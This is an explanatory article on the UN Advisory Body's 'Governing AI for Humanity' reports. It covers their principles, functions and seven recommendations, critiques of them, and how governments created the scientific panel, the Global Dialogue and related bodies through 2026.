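# "Governing AI for Humanity": the UN advisory body's interim and final reports

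## Who wrote the reports, and how the first led to the second

*Governing AI for Humanity* is the title of two United Nations reports on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, wrote both for the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The interim report, published on 21 December 2023, covered principles and functions for AI governance. The final report, published on 19 September 2024, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Advisory Body decided against recommending an international AI agency. Governments have since taken up the first two recommendations in altered form. The General Assembly created a 40-member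 scientific panel in August 2025, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026.

### The Advisory Body and its mandate

Guterres had proposed such a group in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He launched it on 26 October 2023, after a year of rapid advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise, which could deepen global inequality. He added, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", that malicious use could weaken trust in institutions and threaten democracy. He wanted advice in time for negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted on 22 September 2024.

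Anyone could nominate an expert, including themselves, through the United Nations' public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which closed on 31 August 2023. The UN's 193 Member States also put forward names. There were more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries.

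The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists five members who worked for technology companies. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The others were Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group also included officials from governments such as the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Kenya, many academics, and people from civil society, among them Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. Its geographical spread is partly due to how the UN counted, because the list places all four members from American companies under other countries: Manyika under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania, Crampton under New Zealand and Rajani under India.

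The terms of reference, reprinted in Annex B of the final report, required the group to give Guterres an analysis of options by the end of 2023 and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report could include recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency", but did not have to. The group also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for proposals that would take powers away from anyone. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget. The secretariat was based in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was one of the group's 39 members.

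Members served in a personal capacity, and each report carries a note that it represents a "majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and members' employers did not endorse the reports. A sentence in either report therefore shows what most members would accept, but it is not evidence that Murati agreed with it, let alone OpenAI. The annexes contain no votes or dissenting opinions, though the text occasionally reveals a division. For example, box 6 of the final report attributes to "some Advisory Body members" the view that AI trained on a person's own data may mark an inflection point for human beings. A group drafting on these terms will usually keep the points that few members oppose and soften the rest.

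### Diagnosis, principles and functions

The interim report starts from what the advisory body called a "global governance deficit". The body argued in paragraph 12 that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states develop AI and collect its rewards, while the harms spread unevenly. National rules stop at borders, but AI systems cross them (paragraph 35), and in many countries governance amounts to self-regulation by developers (paragraph 42). The body acknowledged that many guidelines already existed, but found no global agreement on how to implement them. It also found that communities in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly of Africa, Asia and Latin America, had been largely absent from the discussion.

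AI's cross-border reach shows that states need to coordinate, but not that they need to do so through the UN. They could instead use the G7 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The case for the UN depends on its membership, because all states already sit there and have accepted its Charter. The Advisory Body mostly asserted this point in the interim report, then tried to prove it in the final report nine months later with a count of countries.

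Five guiding principles follow in paragraphs 46 to 56:

1. Governance should include everyone and benefit everyone.
2. It should serve the public interest. The group held that self-regulation would not be enough for this, and called in paragraph 49 for binding norms that states enforce.
3. It should develop in step with the governance of data and promote data commons, meaning pools of data open to many users.
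4. It should be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society working alongside governments.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development goals that UN members set for 2030.

Under the fourth principle, the group also wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure" (paragraph 53), which left open the possibility of an agency.

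The interim report lists seven functions that an international regime would perform, but not who would perform them. A diagram orders them by "institutional hardness", which the report does not define but which seems to mean a scale running roughly from advice to obligation. The softest function is regular scientific assessment, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. Function 2 would make national rules compatible with one another and with international norms, and function 3 would harmonise technical standards and safety frameworks. Function 4 concerns the legal and testing arrangements that a start-up needs to work across borders. Function 5 would share talent, data and compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Function 6 covers risk monitoring, incident reports and emergency response. Function 7 is compliance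 and accountability, on which the Advisory Body said only that it could not "rule out" a need for binding norms and enforcement (paragraph 73).

The group also split these functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessment would take six to twelve months, and negotiating norms two to three years. Enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would each take more than three years, which meant after December 2026, counting from publication.

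### Criticism and consultation

The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, praised the diagnosis but doubted that the remedies matched it. He asked why interoperability was the solution if the problem was concentrated power. Compatible rules give multinational companies predictability, but a country with its own approach to data might do better to keep it. The interim report did not mention competition law, an obvious tool against concentrated economic power. It also omitted the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), despite the fifth principle, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover states' duties and companies' responsibilities when business harms people. Kaye also pointed out that the third principle favours both protecting personal data and actively using it, with no rule for when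 the two conflict.

The Advisory Body met some of these objections. Principle 5 drew the strongest support of the five in the consultation, according to box 7 of the final report, and the group declared that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance. It also invoked the Guiding Principles (paragraph 79). Kaye wanted a central role for OHCHR, but the report only lists it among the bodies that could lend staff to the AI office (paragraph lxii). On competition, the group said briefly that antitrust belongs to national and regional authorities, though international action could help local start-ups get training data from abroad (paragraph 172). It did not resolve the conflict over personal data. Its proposed data framework would neither create new data rights nor prescribe how existing ones apply internationally (paragraph 175).

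A second criticism was that the proposed functions were too weak. In its submission *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, called them "shockingly under-ambitious", saying that six of the seven involved only observation, soft law or self-regulation. That count is slightly harsh, since function 6 includes a global emergency response. But the Advisory Body then moved further from what AlgorithmWatch wanted. In paragraph 50 of the final report, it relayed feedback that the harder functions would first need treaty obligations and that the case for building institutions around them had not yet been made. Not all the feedback agreed, since box 7 also mentions requests for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Critics also disagreed about extreme risks. AlgorithmWatch objected to talk of an "existential threat",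 while researchers from Oxford and New York University wrote in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* that the subject had received too little attention.

The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also reported holding 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of single subjects, with more than 500 participants, but Annex D lists 19 sessions on 15 subjects, held between 29 March and 24 May 2024. Three dealt with peace and security, and others with children, agriculture, faith and open-source AI. None was about existential risk, although the Global Priorities Institute had asked for one in its submission.

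Two surveys added to this material. The survey on risks, held in May 2024, had responses from 348 experts in 68 countries, and the one on opportunities had about 120. The technology envoy's office ran the risk survey. It invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, then sought more people from regions often neglected in such discussions. Half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group and half came from elsewhere. The balance is good for a consultation, but a sample recruited through personal networks cannot represent AI experts in general. The Advisory Body drafted its final text in under three months.

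### Three gaps and 118 absent countries

People the Advisory Body consulted had also asked for a fuller map of existing efforts (paragraph 52). In response, it divided the "deficit" into three gaps.

The coordination gap is the risk that separate initiatives produce incompatible rules. This risk exists inside the UN too, where the Advisory Body found 27 instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 other documents specifically about AI, none of them binding (paragraph 74). The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. Follow-up is weak, many countries lack the means to use AI for public purposes, and there is no dedicated fund to help them (paragraphs 78 to 81). The representation gap concerns who takes part in AI governance, and the Advisory Body's best-known figures are about this gap.

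It took seven initiatives from outside the UN that span more than one region:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), both from international AI summits

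A country counted as a party only if it had itself endorsed the relevant document; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Of the 193 Member States, 7 had joined all seven initiatives and 118 had joined none. Of the other 68, 44 had joined only one or two.

The first figure partly reflects the choice of texts. The seven countries that had joined all seven initiatives are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and one of the sampled texts is a G7 statement, so no other country could have joined all seven. Without that text, nine countries would have a full score. The count of 118 countries that had joined none would not change, because every G7 country had also joined the other six initiatives. The 118 consist of 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America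 and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe, with none in the Western group.

Still, the figure of 118 countries covers only these initiatives, not AI governance as a whole. The sample omits regional efforts and all UN work, including General Assembly resolution 78/265 on AI, which Member States adopted unanimously in March 2024. The count also treats signing a summit declaration as equal to spending two years drafting a convention, so it measures endorsement but is a poor measure of influence. Some countries may have chosen not to join, since the OECD principles, the G7 process and the Council of Europe convention are all open to non-members. The Advisory Body acknowledged this openness in note 16 but replied that it might not bring representation fast enough.

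Only the slides by the UN AI Advisory Body's secretariat, *Governing AI for Humanity*, report that just 9 of the 60 leading AI nations are among the 118 absent countries. Most of the absent countries will therefore use AI or live with its effects without building much of it. This fits the group's fairness argument that people should have a say in rules for a technology that affects them (paragraph 67). It gives weaker support to the claim that governance must be global to be effective (paragraph 68), because agreements among the countries that build AI could reach most developers.

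### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The Advisory Body presented its recommendations as answers to the three gaps. Of the interim report's functions, 1 to 5 each have at least a partial counterpart in the recommendations, and the AI office would support the other mechanisms. The two hardest functions, 6 and 7, received no institution. Function 6 was reduced to voluntary sharing of incidents in the policy dialogue and occasional reports by the panel on new risks. Compliance and enforcement, the core of function 7, moved to paragraph 209 of the final report, which lists things an international agency could do if governments decided to create one.

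| Function in the interim report, from soft to hard | Mechanism in the final report (recommendation number) |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientific assessment | Scientific panel (1) |
| 2. Compatible rules, in line with international norms | Policy dialogue (2) |
| 3. Standards, safety and risk frameworks | Standards exchange (3) |
| 4. Development and use across borders | Capacity network (4) and data framework (6), in part |
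| 5. Shared data, compute and talent | Capacity network (4), global fund (5), data framework (6) |
| 6. Risk monitoring, incident reports, emergency response | No institution |
| 7. Binding norms, compliance and accountability | No institution |

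## The scientific panel, policy dialogue and standards exchange: design and government response

The Advisory Body meant its first three recommendations to work together. Scientists on the panel would assess AI's capabilities and risks, governments would discuss those assessments in the policy dialogue, and the standards exchange would use them when comparing technical standards. None of the three could bind a government or a company. Governments have since set up the panel and the dialogue in simpler form, and three standards organisations have built a database that provides part of what the exchange was meant to offer.

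### The proposed panel

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 volunteers for an initial period of three to five years (paragraph 99). Nominations would work much as they had for the Advisory Body. The panel would meet mostly online, with perhaps two full meetings a year in person. A steering committee would set its research agenda and review its work. Staff would come from the proposed AI office and from UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture.

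The panel would summarize existing research, including work by the OECD and a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI commissioned by the British government, and would not necessarily do its own (paragraph 96). Its main product would be an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where more research is needed. It would also publish a quarterly digest on areas where AI could serve the SDGs, and ad hoc reports when a new risk or a serious gap in governance appeared. The annual survey of risks would help set the policy dialogue's agenda, while findings on the state of the technology would go to the standards exchange and the capacity network (paragraph 97).

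The case for such a panel is that knowledge of AI is unequally distributed. Companies with expensive laboratories know far more about AI than the rest of the world (paragraph 89), and the cost of compute has helped move basic research into those companies, where financial interests may influence it (paragraph 97). But the Advisory Body gave the panel no right to demand information. The panel could offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas, but would otherwise depend on what companies publish or volunteer. It could therefore help a ministry in a small country catch up with the public literature, though it would reveal little of what developers keep private.

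Box 9 uses the question of how open AI systems should be as an example of what the panel could address. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to coordinate work on a graded definition of openness, partly to stop companies from calling a system open when they had released little of it. The box also contains an error that shows why expert help would be useful. The Advisory Body wrote that most open-source models reach users through a programming interface, without the original code. That describes hosted systems such as GPT-3, which a diagram in the same box separates from downloadable and fully open ones.

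### The proposed dialogue

Governments would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, together with companies and civil society (paragraph 108). One meeting might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Part of each session would cover national approaches, and part would bring in outside expertise. The Advisory Body left open whether all Member States would attend or only a rotating group balanced by region.

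The final report proposed the policy dialogue with a modest aim, to give countries that disagree a regular place to talk. It described global governance of every aspect of AI as both impossible and undesirable, since states' interests diverge (paragraph 105), and the international AI summits as too changeable to serve as that regular place. Brazil, China and Ireland, for example, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand joined only at Seoul (note 31).

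The most practical part of the plan was incident sharing, in which governments would voluntarily report significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies. That threshold is high, and governments have obvious reasons not to disclose such large failures. With only two meetings a year, many reports would also arrive months after the incident, too late to help other countries respond, though they could still help them prepare for similar incidents.

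### What the Compact's drafts already contained

Governments were discussing both bodies almost six months before the final report appeared. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, presented a "zero draft" (the UN's term for a first draft) in early April 2024, according to Global Policy UN Watch's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Zero Draft* (2024). Paragraph 49 of the draft *Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2024) would have committed governments to an International Scientific Panel on AI, with reports every six months and early warnings where necessary. It also included an annual global dialogue on AI governance.

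The final report therefore cannot have been the origin of either body. The interim report of December 2023 is a more likely origin, because scientific assessment was the first of its seven functions. A February 2024 outline of the Compact had a heading on governing emerging technologies, including AI, "for humanity", which resembles the Advisory Body's title. *Maximizing the Impact of the UN's Proposed Global Digital Compact*, on the technology policy blog Project DISCO, predicted that the Advisory Body's work would influence that part of the Compact. Ideas may also have passed informally between the two groups that spring.

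Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) warned negotiators not to pre-empt the Advisory Body while it was still consulting. The group, which works on human rights and technology, also asked for annual instead of six-monthly reports. It wanted the panel to state disagreements openly, because the search for consensus on the UN's climate panel had created pressure to soften or drop politically awkward concerns.

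The drafts then changed mainly on who would take part in the dialogue. The April version included experts from civil society, academia, companies and government AI safety institutes. In May, United Nations drafters replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group" of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance. The United Nations draft of 26 June restored the dialogue but made it one among Member States, with other groups supplying "inputs". By then, the panel's reports had become annual and it no longer had an early-warning task. UN members adopted the Compact, which included a panel and a dialogue, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report.

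### What governments created

Member States began consultations on the details in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They settled these details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

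| Feature | Compact draft, April 2024 | Final report, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | No number | 30–50 | 40 |
| Selection | Left to later talks | Nomination by states and self-nomination | Open call; Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Regular reports | Every six months | Annual report, quarterly SDG digests | Annual report |
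| New risks | Early warning | Ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs, at the panel's discretion |
| Dialogue meetings | Once a year | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | No provision | Voluntary sharing | No provision |
| Military AI | Outside the dialogue's safety work | No exclusion | Outside both bodies' remit |
| Written result of dialogue | No provision | No provision | Co-chairs' summary |

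Governments dropped most of the features that distinguished the final report's design from the April draft, including the second yearly meeting, the quarterly digests, the steering committee and incident sharing. Nothing replaced incident sharing. The loss of ad hoc reports matters less, because the panel can write a thematic brief on any new risk it chooses.

The UN General Assembly also added its own rules. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they may describe a policy's effects but should not tell governments to adopt it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

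The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) had more than 2,600 candidates, Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had chosen, for terms that end in February 2029. The panel held its first meeting on 3 March and met in person in Madrid in April. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

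The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems. It also notes that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues and another annual report for May 2027.

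The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, opening five days after the report came out. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting, which took place alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. The Dialogue had formally launched in New York on 25 September 2025, at an event IISD described in *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which is the link the Advisory Body wanted, but five days gave delegations little time to read an assessment of seven fields and form a position on it.

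Resolution 79/325 provides for the co-chairs to summarize the discussion. Such a summary commits nobody, so the Geneva Dialogue was not going to produce rules. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, have the harder task of holding negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Compact in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, well before the panel members' terms end.

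### The panel's independence

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Tony Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, argued that a scientific panel needs both credibility among scientists and legitimacy among governments, and that increasing one can reduce the other. On the climate panel, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

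The UN Scientific Panel has no such approval step, so it can publish every year and include findings that governments dislike. But those findings are easier to ignore because no government has agreed to them.

Oweke's sharper concern was the panel's ties to companies. Governments broadly agreed in the negotiations that the panel should be independent of large technology firms, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such firms in the United States. The Advisory Body had a similar share of company employees. There is a case for including them, because a panel meant to narrow the knowledge gap between companies and everyone else needs people with experience inside a leading laboratory, but they will be assessing their employers' products.

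Resolution 79/325 partly answers the concern. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Disclosure lets readers discount a member's views but does not remove the conflict of interest, and the UN General Assembly did not specify when a member should stand aside. Oweke pointed out that the Assembly also left the panel's rules of procedure undefined because governments could not agree on them. A plenary of all member states decides such rules for the climate and biodiversity panels.

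The dispute has since widened to funders. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A link to a company's funder is less direct than a salary from the company, but it is harder for readers to spot, which is a reason to publish the disclosures.

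Governments also worried about the UN's influence. An early draft of the resolution would have drawn the secretariat from the UN's digital office, ITU and UNESCO, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, Oweke wrote, and Member States did not want to give the digital office sole charge. The final text asks the Secretary-General to find support across the UN system.

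### The standards exchange

A technical standard is a published specification of terms, tests or procedures that many organisations can follow. The main international bodies that write AI standards are ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By the Advisory Body's count, they had together published 3 AI standards by 2018, 58 by 2022 and 117 by June 2024.

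That rise alone does not show a problem, since 117 standards could cover 117 different subjects. Paragraphs 113 to 115 give better evidence: standards bodies had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, computer scientists and social scientists often interpreted the same concept differently, and few standards dealt with AI's energy use. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The Advisory Body gave no example of two contradictory standards, however, so the size of those costs is hard to judge.

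Standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would use the proposed exchange to maintain a register of definitions and applicable standards, debate the quality of those standards and identify gaps. The exchange would not write standards itself. The scientific panel would advise on technical questions, and the policy dialogue would advise on ethical and legal ones (paragraph 120). The Advisory Body also suggested that ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE lead a summit on AI standards, with yearly follow-up (paragraph 121).

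On 14 October 2024, less than four weeks after the final report, ISO, IEC and ITU announced a summit for 2025, as The Auditor reported in *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024). That month they also proposed an AI Standards Exchange Database, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The database opened in July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports, a figure from Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. This total includes reports and documents from other organisations, so it does not show that the number of standards grew sixfold from 117 in a year.

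ITU traces the database to the Compact, but the Compact's April, May and June 2024 drafts only called on standards bodies to collaborate, and the term "AI standards exchange" matches the Advisory Body's recommendation. Of the first three recommendations, the standards exchange is the one where the final report most plausibly influenced what followed.

The database does less than the Advisory Body proposed. It sorts standards by industry, application and the human activity that the AI system automates, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, and it links to documents instead of storing them. ITU planned for a committee of contributing standards bodies to oversee it, which is a narrower group than one with seats for civil society and independent scientists. A hospital or start-up can use the database to find relevant standards, though it will have to buy some of them. The database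 will not help them choose between two definitions of fairness.

The summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. The three organisations issued a joint statement, which ISO published in *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). They promised to include social as well as technical considerations in standards and to better understand how standards affect human rights. The Advisory Body had criticised the neglect of both. They also promised a more inclusive community of standards developers and more work with companies on training and skills. These commitments are general and do not include a shared vocabulary.

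### Governments' positions

The United States has changed its position most. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's resolution 78/265 on AI, and it did not force a vote on resolution 79/325 in August 2025. In February 2026, it asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members and opposed them. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

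This argument applies poorly to the panel, which may only summarise research and cannot prescribe policy. It is stronger against the Dialogue, because the "common understandings" due in 2027 could become a basis for later rules, although governments would still have to negotiate and consent to them.

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 Member States did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, WTOP reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's reported links to Russian institutions and a role in managing a state-owned bank.

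Developing countries see the UN as the place where they get a say. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of developing countries. It regretted the vote and called for frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China itself urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. According to Oweke, the bloc had argued during the negotiations that governments should have a loose link to the panel for guidance and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

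The European Union and the United Kingdom maintained that position in February 2026. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, told the Assembly that the panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence. The British representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence, write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures, the United Nations reported. Those procedures would fill part of the gap governments left in resolution 79/325.

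Some of the largest powers are also working outside these UN mechanisms. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, which governments had left out of the Global Dialogue.

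## The capacity network, global fund, data framework and AI office: design and follow-up

Recommendations 4 to 6 address the AI divide, the gap between countries that have the talent, compute and data to use AI and those that do not. The UN AI Advisory Body did not think every society needs engineers who can build their own models (paragraph 131). But a country that buys or borrows AI still needs people who understand what the systems can and cannot do, or it will have to rely on the seller's claims.

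The best-known evidence for the divide is that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" is in a developing country, and that only one African country appears in the top 300 (paragraph 134). But the Advisory Body conceded in note 38 that most such clusters lack graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, and are of limited use for advanced AI. The ranking therefore mostly counts scientific supercomputers. It is also a poor guide to who can rent GPUs from a cloud company, which is how most developers get them (paragraph 135).

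The evidence on data is narrower but doesn't have this flaw. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, one in Europe, one in Asia and the rest in North America (paragraph 139). In August 2024, the Advisory Body also asked experts when AI would probably bring major progress on the SDGs. Of these, 46 per cent expected it within three years in richer countries, but only 21 per cent expected it that soon in poorer ones (box 11). These answers are opinions, and the survey covered only AI's possible benefits.

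### The capacity network

The proposed network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region (paragraph 151). The centres would provide researchers and social entrepreneurs with trainers, compute and data, teach officials how to govern AI, and offer online courses and fellowships. The Advisory Body wanted all of this provided together, because compute is useless without skilled people and data (paragraph 137).

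One of its examples, in box 13, is a model that trains farmers in their local language. Suppose a small team in a low-income country wants to adapt an open model, one that anyone can download and modify, to advise farmers in a language that commercial chatbots handle badly. The nearest centre could provide an instructor, time on a shared computer for fine-tuning (further training on specialised examples), and a sandbox, which is a controlled setting for testing the system. The sandbox may matter most, because farmers would be worse off with a model that recommends the wrong dose of pesticide than with no model.

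The centres would not need to own much hardware. The Advisory Body hoped they could use machines that stand idle part of the time, but acknowledged that different hardware is hard to connect and that urgent work such as weather forecasting must come first (paragraph 136). It did not explain why owners would lend their idle machines.

The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building was established in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened, when representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the network can be clearly traced to the final report. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes it to the Advisory Body's recommendation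 and to an initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. In paragraph 62 of the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres invited Member States to create such centres. Zawya reported that Saudi Arabia and Kenya, with support from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), then used a meeting in Riyadh to urge other countries to join.

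The members plan to develop training programmes, share knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure. The computing would help the farming team most, but promoting infrastructure is a much weaker commitment than granting access to it. Training is further along. One founding member, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, spent the previous year teaching officials and researchers from the Global South about AI ethics and security governance. Officials trained by one country's centre may absorb that country's views on regulation, which is a good reason to have centres in several regions.

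The capacity network could duplicate work the UN already does. United Nations University's *Global AI Network* (2026) lists 131 members in 37 countries, 71 per cent of them from the Global South. ITU runs a coalition for AI skills, and UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. The Advisory Body saw the capacity network partly as a platform for matching countries with existing centres (paragraph xliii), and wrote that the AI office would "connect rather than reinvent" when linking those centres (paragraph 154). This is a fair answer to the concern about duplication if the network matches countries with centres, but a weaker one if it offers another set of courses. The university network's stated aims include research, policy advice and training but not compute, so the capacity network could add most by sharing compute.

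### The global fund

The Advisory Body proposed the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum capacity in every region to understand AI, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or in-kind support, such as compute, models and staff time. A board drawn from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies would oversee the spending, much of it through the capacity network. For the farming team, the fund could help pay for the shared computer, and the team would pay a modest usage fee. The fund could also pay specialists to assemble a reliable set of local farming advice, which no company has a commercial reason to produce (box 13).

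The Advisory Body estimated the fund's cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind (Box 8). It called this estimate "indicative" and did not show how it arrived at it. Note 37 mentions a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a large language model. The whole fund could pay for 5 to 14 such runs a year. Divided equally among the 92 Member States that the UN classes as vulnerable (the least developed, landlocked developing and small island countries), it would provide roughly $4 million to $11 million each a year.

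That would not make any of them a developer of leading models, and the Advisory Body disclaimed any intention to guarantee compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire" (paragraph 159). The fund was meant for small and medium-sized models and for fine-tuning, which needs far less compute than training a large model from scratch. According to note 37, owning the GPUs would have cost the company many times less than renting them. This is hard to believe for a single three-month run, because a buyer pays the full price of the machines. It could be true if the machines stayed busy for years afterwards, which is an argument for sharing them.

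It is harder to say who would pay. The Advisory Body argued that existing funds were too small or had other purposes. The UN's Joint SDG Fund had financed one project of $250,000 through its digital transformation stream, and companies had given the whole fund only $83,155 since 2017 (box 8). These figures show a funding gap, but they also suggest that a new UN fund would struggle to raise money from companies.

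In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's recommendation into account, according to the UN's *Objective 5.9*. They did not create the fund itself. In his July 2025 report, Guterres proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a first group of countries over two to four years (paragraph 40). This is similar in scale to the Advisory Body's yearly estimate, which adds up to $700 million to $4 billion over the same period.

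The UN Secretary-General's design, however, put less weight than the Advisory Body's on resources that developers could share across borders. He sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build leading models, and reserved the fund mainly for the lowest two, where private investors expect too little return. Each country would build a minimum of skills, compute, data and models under a national strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024 (paragraph 16). Under his plan, the farming team might have to wait until its government had a strategy and a grant.

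Guterres also suggested several ways to raise the money:

- Technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions. His precedent was an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but he envisaged donations here and not a tax.
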